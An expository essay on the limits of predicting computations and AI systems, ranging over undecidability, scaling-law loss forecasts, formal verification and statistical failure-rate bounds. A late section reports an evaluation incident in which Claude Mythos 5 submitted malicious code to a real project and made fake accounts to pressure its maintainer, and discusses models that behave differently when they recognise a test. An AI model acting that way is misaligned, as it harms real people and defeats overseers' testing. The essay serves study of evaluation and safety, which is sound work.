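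A system's appearance is a poor guide to whether its later states can be predicted without running every step. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ, and the rows that follow a random starting row look just as disordered. Yet after 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 exactly when the starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right differ, so one comparison replaces about a million cell updates.

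### Chaos and undecidable dynamics

If a question about a system sets no time limit, simulating the system may never answer it. For example, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) mentions that it is undecidable whether a certain pattern, labelled F, will ever appear in the cellular automaton Rule 110, given the middle segment of the starting row.

Cristopher Moore found the same kind of question in mechanics in 1990. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes his imaginary pinball machine, in which a single ball bounces between fixed bumpers. The digits of the ball's starting position store a Turing machine's tape, much as in Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks. Curved bumpers shift these digits to imitate the Turing machine's steps. The ball leaves the pinball machine if and only if the Turing machine halts,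 so no algorithm can decide, for every arrangement of bumpers and every starting position, whether the ball will ever leave.

Chaos is a different obstacle, in which small errors in the starting state grow until they make the forecast useless. A simple example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole part each time. An error of one billionth grows to more than a half after 29 steps. But someone who knows the starting number exactly can forecast the sequence easily. From 1/3, it alternates between 2/3 and 1/3 forever. For any starting fraction p/q, the state after t steps is (2^t·p mod q)/q, and repeated squaring modulo q gives the state after 10^18 steps with about 60 squarings.

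So a chaotic system can have an excellent shortcut. Engineers design digital computers so that small electrical errors do not grow, but this does not make the halting problem decidable. In Moore's device, the general question about the ball's fate is undecidable even when the starting position has finitely many digits, all of them known.

The device needs unlimited precision to work as a universal computer. In a box a metre wide, placing the ball to within the width of a proton would store about 50 binary digits, enough for a tape of about 50 cells. Similar limits apply to other undecidable questions in physics. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, from the interactions between neighbouring particles, whether a flat material has a spectral gap, which is a minimum energy needed to lift it out of its lowest state. Aaronson stresses in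 *Ask an unbounded question, get an uncomputable answer* that the theorem concerns the limit of an infinitely large grid. For any fixed size, one can in principle calculate all the energies from a matrix, but the matrix soon becomes too large in practice. For 20 by 20 particles with two states each, it has 2^400 rows, slightly more than the number of operations in Lloyd's limit, though cleverer methods may avoid writing it out.

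Some physicists told Quanta Magazine that undecidability has little practical significance. Moore disagrees, and other researchers note that scientists cannot do without infinite idealisations, such as treating the ocean as a continuous fluid. That is a good reason to use the idealisations, but it does not make weather forecasting undecidable. A forecast is for a specific date, and questions about a specific date are decidable, though they may still be infeasible to answer in time.

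### Skipping ahead in Antihydra

Antihydra looks like a good candidate for irreducibility, because the sequence of even and odd values of its number h resembles coin tosses. Each round multiplies h by 3/2 and rounds down. After t rounds, h has about 0.585t binary digits, and each round has to update all of them, so simulating t rounds directly takes about 0.29t^2 digit operations.

BusyBeaverWiki reproduces a short program by the mathematician Greg Kuperberg that takes almost linear time. To advance h by t rounds, it splits off the last t binary digits, so that h = q·2^t + r, where r is less than 2^t. The value after t rounds is then

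3^t·q + (the value that r reaches after t rounds).

The formula works because q·2^t can be halved t times without a remainder. Each round multiplies the q·2^t part by exactly 3/2, so rounding affects only the part that started as r.

For example, take h = 27 and t = 2. Since 27 = 6·4 + 3, q is 6 and r is 3. Two rounds take 3 to 4 and then to 6, so the result is 9·6 + 6 = 60. Running the two rounds directly on 27 gives 40 and then 60.

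The program computes a long run by doing the first half of the rounds this way and then the second half. It handles each remainder r by the same method, halving the number of rounds each time, until few enough remain to simulate directly. Nearly all the computing time goes to multiplying very large numbers, which known algorithms can do in little more than linear time. The script tracks only h, but the same recursion can also keep track of c, which determines whether the machine halts, because the pattern of even and odd values over the next t rounds depends only on r.

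Directly simulating the 2^38 rounds that contributors have followed would need about 2 × 10^22 digit operations. A processor that handled 64 digits at a time, a billion times a second, would take roughly 11,000 years.

This does not settle whether Antihydra halts, because the method computes a chosen number of rounds and the halting question sets no limit on that number. Doubling the number of rounds takes a little over twice the time, however many have already been computed. The method does show how little can be inferred from a sequence that looks patternless. A claim that a particular system is irreducible usually means that nobody has found a trick like Kuperberg's, not that anyone has proved a lower bound.

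### Learning in games

People would also like to know the outcome of training in advance. The strongest undecidability result about learning concerns several learners that adapt to one another, as in generative adversarial networks, where one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, study the replicator dynamic, one of the simplest learning rules. Let x_i be the share of strategy i in a population, and let A be a table of the payoffs of each strategy against each other one. The shares change at the rate

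dx_i/dt = x_i·((Ax)_i − x·Ax),

where (Ax)_i is the payoff of strategy i against the current mixture and x·Ax is the average payoff. Strategies that do better than average grow, and the others shrink.

The proof that this rule can imitate every Turing machine starts from a result about flows by Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and Daniel Peralta-Salas. They constructed polynomial equations of degree 58 for a point moving on a 17-dimensional sphere. The point's starting position encodes a Turing machine's input, and the point enters a certain region if and only if the machine halts with a given output. Andrade and colleagues extend these equations to the space around the sphere, shift them so that all coordinates stay positive, and apply an earlier theorem that embeds such equations exactly in the replicator dynamic of some game. In that game, no algorithm can decide for every starting mixture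 and every region whether learning ever reaches the region.

Andrade and colleagues infer that no algorithm can decide in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy, because this is a special case of deciding whether learning reaches a given region. This does not follow, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. A proof would need games in which learning approaches an equilibrium exactly when a machine halts.

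The construction is also far from ordinary training. The upper bound on the number of strategies is about 1.25 × 10^17, though according to the paper far fewer would probably be enough. The construction uses continuous time and exact real numbers for the shares, whereas practical algorithms run in discrete steps. For the discrete version of this rule, called multiplicative weights, the theorem covers only Turing machines whose outcome is determined within a number of steps chosen in advance. The known bound on the gap between the two versions grows exponentially with time, so the step size has to shrink as the computation gets longer. When the paper appeared, it was not known whether one fixed step size could support unlimited computation.

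Even in a game that simulates a universal computer, a player's average regret under the replicator dynamic is predictable in the long run. Regret is how much more the player would have earned by always using the single strategy that was best in hindsight. Total regret stays below a fixed limit in every game, so average regret shrinks towards zero whatever path the players' strategies take.

### Finding the best weights

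A single network trained on fixed data has no opponent. The known hardness results about it concern a different question, namely whether any choice of weights and constants brings its total error on the data below a given threshold.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). This class contains the problems that can be quickly translated into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and lies within PSPACE, so the training problem is decidable. Most researchers believe the problem is harder than SAT. One reason is that a solution may involve irrational numbers, as x^2 = 2 does, so writing it down does not always give a short certificate.

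Their proof allowed networks with specially chosen connections. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) showed that the problem is just as hard for two-layer ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. For smooth units such as the sigmoid, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that the problem might not even be decidable.

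If P ≠ ∃ℝ, these theorems rule out a fast general method for calculating the lowest error a network could reach on given data. A developer whose training run has stopped improving therefore can't expect a fast general test of whether much better weights exist. But the theorems don't concern the weights that training actually finds. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error and stops after a set number of steps, with no guarantee that the result is the best possible.

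Abrahamsen and colleagues also suggest that their result helps explain why neural networks succeed where SAT solvers fail. This seems doubtful, because the networks that succeed in practice have not solved the ∃ℝ-complete problem.

The exact outcome of gradient descent is easy to define. Anyone with the same data, random choices and rounding can repeat the run and get the same weights. The only obstacle is the amount of computation required. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second would take about three years to complete a run of 10^26.

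### Forecasting the loss

Developers can forecast one result of training, the pretraining loss, with much less computation. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a language model predicts text it has not trained on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

A scaling law is a formula relating this loss to the resources used in training. A typical one is L = E + a/C^b, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation and E is the part of the loss that more computation cannot remove. Developers estimate E, a and b from small training runs and then calculate L for a large one. If b were 0.05, ten times as much computation would remove about 11 per cent of the loss above E. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent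 research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The whole course of a training run can be predictable too. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the loss curves of models of different sizes fall on a single curve after a simple rescaling. This happens when the training settings, such as the size of each change to the weights, are optimal for the amount of data. Researchers can then use a curve from small models to predict where a well-tuned large run should end.

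An average can be regular even if nobody can predict the individual values behind it. The coin model, for example, predicts Antihydra's count c well, but not whether any particular value of h is even. For the same reason, we can learn little about rare behaviour from a correct forecast of the loss. If two models' predictions differ only on one token in a million, and the probabilities they give that token differ by a factor of 1,000, their losses differ by less than 0.00001.

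A scaling law also predicts the loss for a given amount of computation and a given training method, not for a given date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 models that OpenAI trained since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the old trend for nine months from the break would have predicted a fall of 0.017, while the new trend gives 0.117.

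OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which published the data, attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. If so, the break does not refute the scaling laws, but forecasting the loss in a given year also requires forecasting what developers will invent and buy. Part of the apparent break could come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and a separate concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. thezvi doubts that the shape is an artefact but notes that the test set is small.

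Predicting what a model can do from its loss is harder still. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and it does not predict what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Further training after pretraining weakens the connection between loss and ability. IT之家 gives figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

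| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks, made o1 and o3 much more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score.

OpenAI proposed that developers agree not to train models below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan objects that such a limit might lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which raises capability without changing the loss. The limit would then change the relation between loss and capability that it was based on.

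### Forecasts that the system can read

A forecast can also fail because its subject reads it, even if the subject is very simple. For example, an agent with two buttons, left and right, could be programmed to read a forecast of which button it will press and then press the other one. Any forecast this agent reads will be wrong, no matter how much computing power is used to produce it.

Even if the forecast is hidden, an agent that has the predictor's program and enough time to run it on itself can work out the forecast and do the opposite, like the program q in the halting argument.

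The construction rules out any predictor that is exact, public and faster than the agent. Exact means it is right about every agent, including this one. Public means the agent can read the forecast or has the program that produces it. Faster means the forecast is ready within the steps the agent can take before it acts. The construction does not rule out predictors that lack at least one of these properties.

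- **A slower predictor** can run a copy of the agent to the end, which takes too many steps for the agent to repeat before it acts. On a faster machine, the predictor can still have its answer in time.
- **A private predictor** can be exact if the agent can neither see the forecast nor reproduce it. Suppose the agent presses left when it receives no forecast. "Left" is then correct as long as nobody tells the agent. If somebody does, the agent presses right, because the forecast was about a situation that no longer exists.
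- **An inexact predictor** can be right about every agent that ignores forecasts and answer "don't know" about the others.

A forecaster can sometimes predict an agent correctly, even if the agent reads the forecast, by stating a probability. Let f(p) be the probability that the agent presses left after reading that it will do so with probability p. A public forecast is correct if f(p) = p. If f has no jumps, such a p exists, because the graph of f must meet the diagonal somewhere between 0 and 1. For an agent that presses left with probability 1 − p, the correct forecast is one half. Herbert Simon used this kind of argument in 1954 to show that a pollster can in principle publish a correct election forecast even though voters react to it. But if an agent always presses left when p is below one half and always presses right otherwise, f drops from 1 to 0 at one half without meeting the diagonal,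 so no public forecast is correct.

Some statements about the agent remain true whatever it reads. If it has only two buttons, left and right, anyone can publish a proof that it will never press a third. The proof remains correct whichever button the agent presses after reading it.

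## When problems that are hard in general get solved

It is easy to prove that an agent with only two buttons never presses a third, although no algorithm can check such a property for every program. A hardness theorem doesn't show how common the hard inputs are, and the programs people want to check may not be among the hard ones.

### Halting is easy for almost all random programs

In one common model of computation, a fast algorithm solves the halting problem for almost all programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) prove this in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* for Turing machines with n states, two symbols, and a tape that has a leftmost cell and continues forever to the right. A machine that tries to move left from the leftmost cell falls off the tape, which ends the computation but does not count as halting.

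The algorithm runs a program on the blank tape until the program halts, falls off the tape or enters some state for the second time. One of these must happen within n steps, where n is the number of states in the program. The algorithm has its answer in the first two cases and gives up if a state repeats. Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that the proportion of programs on which it gives up approaches zero as n grows.

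1. Choose a program at random by filling in each table entry with any of the possible instructions, all equally likely. Fix a number of steps k.
2. If n is much larger than k, the program almost certainly enters a new state at each of its first k steps, because it has used so few of the n states.
3. The instructions for a new state have played no part in the run so far, so the machine is as likely to move left as right. Its position therefore follows a random walk that starts at the leftmost cell.
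4. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk falls off the end with probability 1. Half of all walks do so on the first step, about 92 per cent within 100 steps and 99 per cent within about 6,400.
5. So choose k large enough for nearly every walk to have fallen off, and then n large enough for nearly every program to avoid repeating a state until then.

Almost all of these programs therefore run off the end of the tape before they do anything interesting. The proof depends on the tape having an end, and Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether the theorem also holds for a tape that is infinite in both directions. For that kind of tape, they could show only that a fixed share of programs is easy to decide. About 13.5 per cent (1/e^2) of large random programs contain no instruction that leads to the halt state, so they clearly never halt.

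"Almost all" also depends on how one lists the programs. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set almost decidable if an algorithm can decide membership on some decidable collection of inputs with density one, which means that the collection's share of the first N inputs tends to 100 per cent as N grows. But one can add trivial inputs to any undecidable problem until the hard ones have density zero. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that if every text file counted as a C++ program, almost every program would fail to compile, so the interesting ones would make up a vanishing share.

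We can therefore infer little from the theorem about programs that people write or train for a purpose. The theorem relies on trivial failures, but programmers throw away code that stops at once, and training favours networks that do something useful. The only way to find out how hard useful programs are to check is to try checking them.

### Solvers and termination provers in practice

SAT solvers are the best-known example of success on an NP-complete problem. Engineers translate questions about chips and software into formulas that can have millions of variables, and solvers settle many of them. A typical solver guesses the value of one variable at a time and fills in every value each guess forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses led to it and adds a clause that rules out that combination.

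Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not a or b" and "not a or not b". If the solver sets a to true, the clauses require b to be both true and false. The solver then adds the clause "not a", which rules out half of all assignments. Formulas from engineering often have a structure that lets such clauses rule out many assignments, because a few inputs to a circuit determine the values on all its wires. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.3 clauses per variable lack this structure, and the same solvers cannot in practice solve some that have only several hundred variables.

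Termination provers try to determine whether a program stops on every input, which is undecidable in general. The main comparison of these tools is the annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition evaluated 62 verification tools on 33,353 questions about C programs, of which 2,328 were about termination. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per question.

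A tool scores 2 points for correctly answering that a program terminates. It scores 1 point for correctly answering that a program can run forever, if it supplies a witness, a description of an infinite run that a separate program can check. It scores nothing for "don't know". It loses 16 points for wrongly answering that a program can run forever, and 32 for wrongly answering that it terminates. Giving either answer therefore raises the tool's expected score only if the answer is more than about 94 per cent likely to be correct.

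PROTON, UAutomizer and AProVE took the first three places for termination in 2025 and, according to SV-COMP (2026), again in 2026. PROTON relies partly on a tool that turns programs into logic formulas, so its success is also evidence about solvers. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) used 1,993 questions about termination and 14,208 about whether a program can reach a forbidden point, all from the 2026 SV-COMP collection.

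Language models can now compete with these tools at giving the right answer, but not at proving it. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the 2025 termination questions, sampling ten answers to each question and recording "don't know" unless all the definite answers agreed. With this method, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind PROTON. But only 41 per cent of GPT-5's correct claims that a program can run forever came with a valid witness.

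Abstaining greatly improved weaker models' scores. Qwen3-32B scored 225 with single answers and 2,895 with the unanimity rule. It abstained on 23 per cent of questions, up from 2 per cent, which avoided many heavy penalties.

Both the tools and the models would probably do worse on arbitrary software than they did here. The collection mixes real code with small programs written to test particular techniques, and the models did worse on longer code. Every question also has a known answer, so the organisers could not include a C version of Antihydra.

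### Three ways round a general impossibility

Engineers can still get useful answers about an undecidable property by restricting the programs they accept, letting the verifier answer "don't know", or requiring the builder to supply a certificate. Each option has a drawback, which can be seen in how it handles loops.

Suppose a programming language allows only loops of the form "repeat n times", where n is fixed before the loop starts and cannot change afterwards. Every program in this language halts, so a verifier can confirm that a program halts just by checking that it follows the language's rules. However, the language cannot express every computation that halts. The Ackermann function, for example, grows too fast for any such program to compute.

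A restriction can make other properties decidable. *Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) describes a programming language whose compiler checks physical units. The compiler represents each unit by its exponents, so a force in kg·m·s^−2 has exponents 1, 1 and −2. Mass times acceleration has the same exponents, so the compiler lets a program subtract it from a force. The compiler rejects subtracting mass times velocity, which has exponents 1, 1 and −1. An algorithm can always solve the resulting equations between exponents. The check does not show that the physics is right, since doubling the mass by mistake leaves the units unchanged.

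A verifier that may answer "don't know" can accept programs in any form. A simple one checks whether the loop lowers some whole-number counter by a fixed amount on every pass and stops when that counter reaches zero or less. The table shows its answers for four loops on whole numbers.

| Loop | Verifier's answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| While x > 0, subtract 1 from x | Halts | Halts |
| While b > 0, replace a with b, and b with the remainder of a divided by b | Don't know | Halts |
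| While x > 0, add 1 to x | Don't know | Runs forever if x starts above zero |
| While x > 1, halve x if it is even, otherwise replace it with 3x + 1 | Don't know | Collatz problem |

The second loop is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. It halts because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so b shrinks on every pass. A verifier with this fact built in would accept the loop. The bbchallenge group made progress on S(5) in the same way, by adding deciders.

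With a certificate, the builder supplies the reason the verifier would otherwise have to find. For example, a loop might run while x is above zero. On each pass, if y is above zero, the loop subtracts 1 from y. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from x and sets y to any positive whole number the user types. No variable shrinks on every pass, and nobody can say in advance how many passes there will be.

The builder's certificate is a dictionary ordering of the pairs (x, y), which compares x first and y only if x is unchanged. The verifier checks that y shrinks while x stays the same in one case, and that x shrinks in the other. The user can therefore reset y only as many times as x can fall, and y counts down to zero between resets, so the loop must end. Checking this ordering takes two short calculations, although finding such an ordering can be arbitrarily difficult.

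The builder can be an untrusted AI system. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a tool that works out what must be true before each dangerous operation in a program, such as opening a file. A language model then has to prove those conditions for the code it writes. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing proofs, because a small proof checker, itself verified, rejects every invalid one.

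That condition matters because checkers can have bugs too. Users can load small programs into the Linux kernel, but only after its eBPF verifier has found them safe. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers using Anthropic's models found previously unknown bugs in this verifier and in the compiler for Rust, which programmers choose partly for its safety checks.

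### Machine-checked software in 2026

Until recently, large proofs about software took experts years. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about compiled code, the instructions a processor carries out. These proofs don't require trusting the compiler.

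The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of varied inputs to find crashes. Claude turned each test into an exact statement about all inputs that meet certain conditions, including a size limit, and then wrote a proof, which the proof assistant Rocq checked. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, counts 239 entry points, the places where outside code can call a library, and about 180 million lines of proof. A typical proof has 600,000 lines, three times as long as the whole seL4 proof.

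Some proofs failed because the library had a bug, so Claude repaired the code and proved the property for the repaired version. One bug, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that ordinary tests are unlikely to try.

The comparison with 20 person-years needs care because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. The library proofs show, for example, that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to the size limit. A decompression library that always returned an empty file could pass that check. The library proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux.

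Google DeepMind's proof about the messaging app Signal is closer to what the seL4 team did. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind verified a compiled version of the app's encryption library against a specification of what the encryption should compute. AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean to reason about the cryptography and 5.3 million to connect that reasoning to the processor's instructions. They flagged 1 per cent of the code for people to review.

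As proofs get easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers cannot foresee everything an application's users will do. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that letting AI write the specifications too can create a false sense of security. The same report quotes Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws in the verified code by testing it.

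An Anthropic experiment suggests how much a specification helps. Researchers collected 21 known bugs in which software breaks a rule that its developers intended but often never wrote down. They asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to find the bugs by trying to informally prove the code correct. Help Net Security reports that the model found 8 when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Part of this gain must be because the rule also hinted at where to look.

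### Proofs about networks that nobody designed

Programmers divide code into named functions and can rewrite a function to make a proof easier, but ordinary training does not favour weights that allow a short proof. Verification tools for networks do not rely on an explanation of why a network works. Another approach is to find the algorithm the network has learned and use it to shorten the proof. Researchers call the search for such algorithms mechanistic interpretability.

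In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers they had trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each proof combines a calculation on a network's weights with a general argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

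Running the network on every input is one such proof. It gives the exact accuracy but takes the most work. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work, but this bound is vacuous, meaning it gives no information.

The team looked for something in between by studying the weights. The networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy whatever they attend to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. For a proof, it is therefore enough to examine sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assume the worst possible order, and derive a bound for all other sequences from these.

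In the table, v is the number of possible values for each input, here 64, and the last column is an average over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Work grows like | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | v^5 | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Examine sequences with at most three different numbers | v^3 | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the learned algorithm | v^2 | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two parts of the network | v^2 | 2^21 | 61.0% |
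| The same, with a cruder limit on what the simplification leaves out | v^2 | 2^22 | 0.0003% |

Examining only the simpler sequences cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The next proof cuts the work by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points.

The bound falls because the learned algorithm describes the weights only approximately. The remainder looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst way it could combine. If 100 unexplained terms each have size 0.01 and random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for a sum of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained errors as a key obstacle to short proofs.

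*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to test competing explanations of the same kind of network. The networks are given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and have to output the result of applying one after the other. The verifier takes an explanation as a hint and returns a lower bound on accuracy that is valid even if the explanation is wrong, although a bad explanation gives a poor bound.

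Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation alone gave a useful bound on accuracy. With the new explanation, it was possible to guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, in a third of the time needed to try every input. The explanation succeeded, but it saved little work because there are only 14,400 inputs to try.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the transformer layers that process each position separately. Checking such a layer on n inputs normally takes work proportional to n times the number of weights. The paper aims for work proportional to n plus the number of weights, which would avoid running the layer on every input. In networks that do modular addition, which is how hours add on a clock, it treats the layer's units as thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve, so a known formula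 for the area can replace most of the calculation.

People had to work out all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could in principle generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a second model trained to describe a network's activity across many layers as a combination of features, which ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. The proof follows this description through the network and adds up its errors. The error after each layer is at most K times the error before it, plus any error the layer adds, where K measures how strongly the layer can magnify a difference.

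If K were 2 and each layer added an error of 0.01, the limit on the total error after ten layers would be 10.23, about a thousand times what one layer adds. For a real 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gives useful bounds for a single layer but vacuous ones for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same unit at once. The researchers reduced this error by training the crosscoder to let one feature dominate each unit. The training raised the dominant feature's average share from 30 to 80 per cent but made the crosscoder's description of the activity about 20 per cent less accurate.

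Even a successful proof of this kind covers only average performance. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy on the largest-of-four task allows a network to fail on almost 800,000 inputs, so it cannot rule out a rare but dangerous response.

Certificates do work for large language models if the claim is narrower. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. Its developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but serving the model with proofs takes about 72 times as much computation per graphics processor as serving it without them.

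This is feasible because the specification is exact and covers a single run. It lets an outside evaluator confirm that a company is serving the model the evaluator tested, but it does not show that the model behaves well on other prompts. The evaluator also cannot assume that a hostile developer's model will be easy to check, because under cryptographic assumptions the developer can build a network that resists every efficient inspection.

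## Estimating behaviour where proof is out of reach

Someone who cannot prove that a model never fails can still estimate how often it fails by running it many times. If the model fails on a fraction p of its queries, the probability that n random, independent test queries produce no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This upper bound equals 0.05 when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So if the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore say that n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

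This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on how likely a high rate was before the tests.

### What clean tests can show

Bounding a failure rate at one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion tests. At a failure rate of one in a billion, a model that answers 200 million queries a day would still fail about once every five days.

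Testing on this scale takes more computation than using the model. Suppose a developer wants less than a 5 per cent chance of any failure in the next N queries, even if the true failure rate equals the upper bound of 3/n. Then 3/n has to be below 0.05/N, so the developer needs about 60 clean tests for every future query.

The rule assumes that the test queries are independent of one another and are drawn from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. A billion rewordings of the same thousand prompts are not independent, so they may reveal little more than the original thousand. Attackers break the second assumption because they choose their queries. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular 20-digit number. An attacker who knows the number can trigger the misbehaviour with a single query, while a tester who tries random 20-digit numbers will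 need around 10^20 attempts to find it.

The second assumption also fails if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation that extended into the real world. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but no harm resulted.

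Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. In its reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers edited the model's summary of its progress to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation. This did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

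Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Clean replays are evidence about how the models will behave in use if better training was the reason. But if the models recognised the test, the 3/n rule bounds only how often they attack when they recognise a test, not how often they attack in use.

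Failures in testing are more informative than clean results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. The July incident supports this advice because the model attacked a real person.

### Heuristic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate a network's failure rate from its weights, without waiting for failures to turn up in samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from facts about the algorithm the network has learned, and then train the network to lower that estimate.

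The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which estimating conditions separately could take far less computation than sampling the final outcome. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by running the network on random inputs would take roughly 10^18 runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. This saving depends on the conditions being independent. If the same inputs trigger all three, the true probability is 10^−6, a trillion times higher.

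A heuristic estimate is a reasoned probability or average for a quantity whose value nobody has proved. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a formal argument about it, and outputs an estimate of the expression's value. A new argument can change a heuristic estimate, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns.

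For example, take the circuit "(x and y) and (y and z)", where each variable is true with probability 1/2. If we treat the two inputs of every gate as independent, each bracket is true with probability 1/4, and the whole circuit with probability 1/16. If we then add a second argument, that both brackets contain y, the estimate becomes 1/8, which is exactly right.

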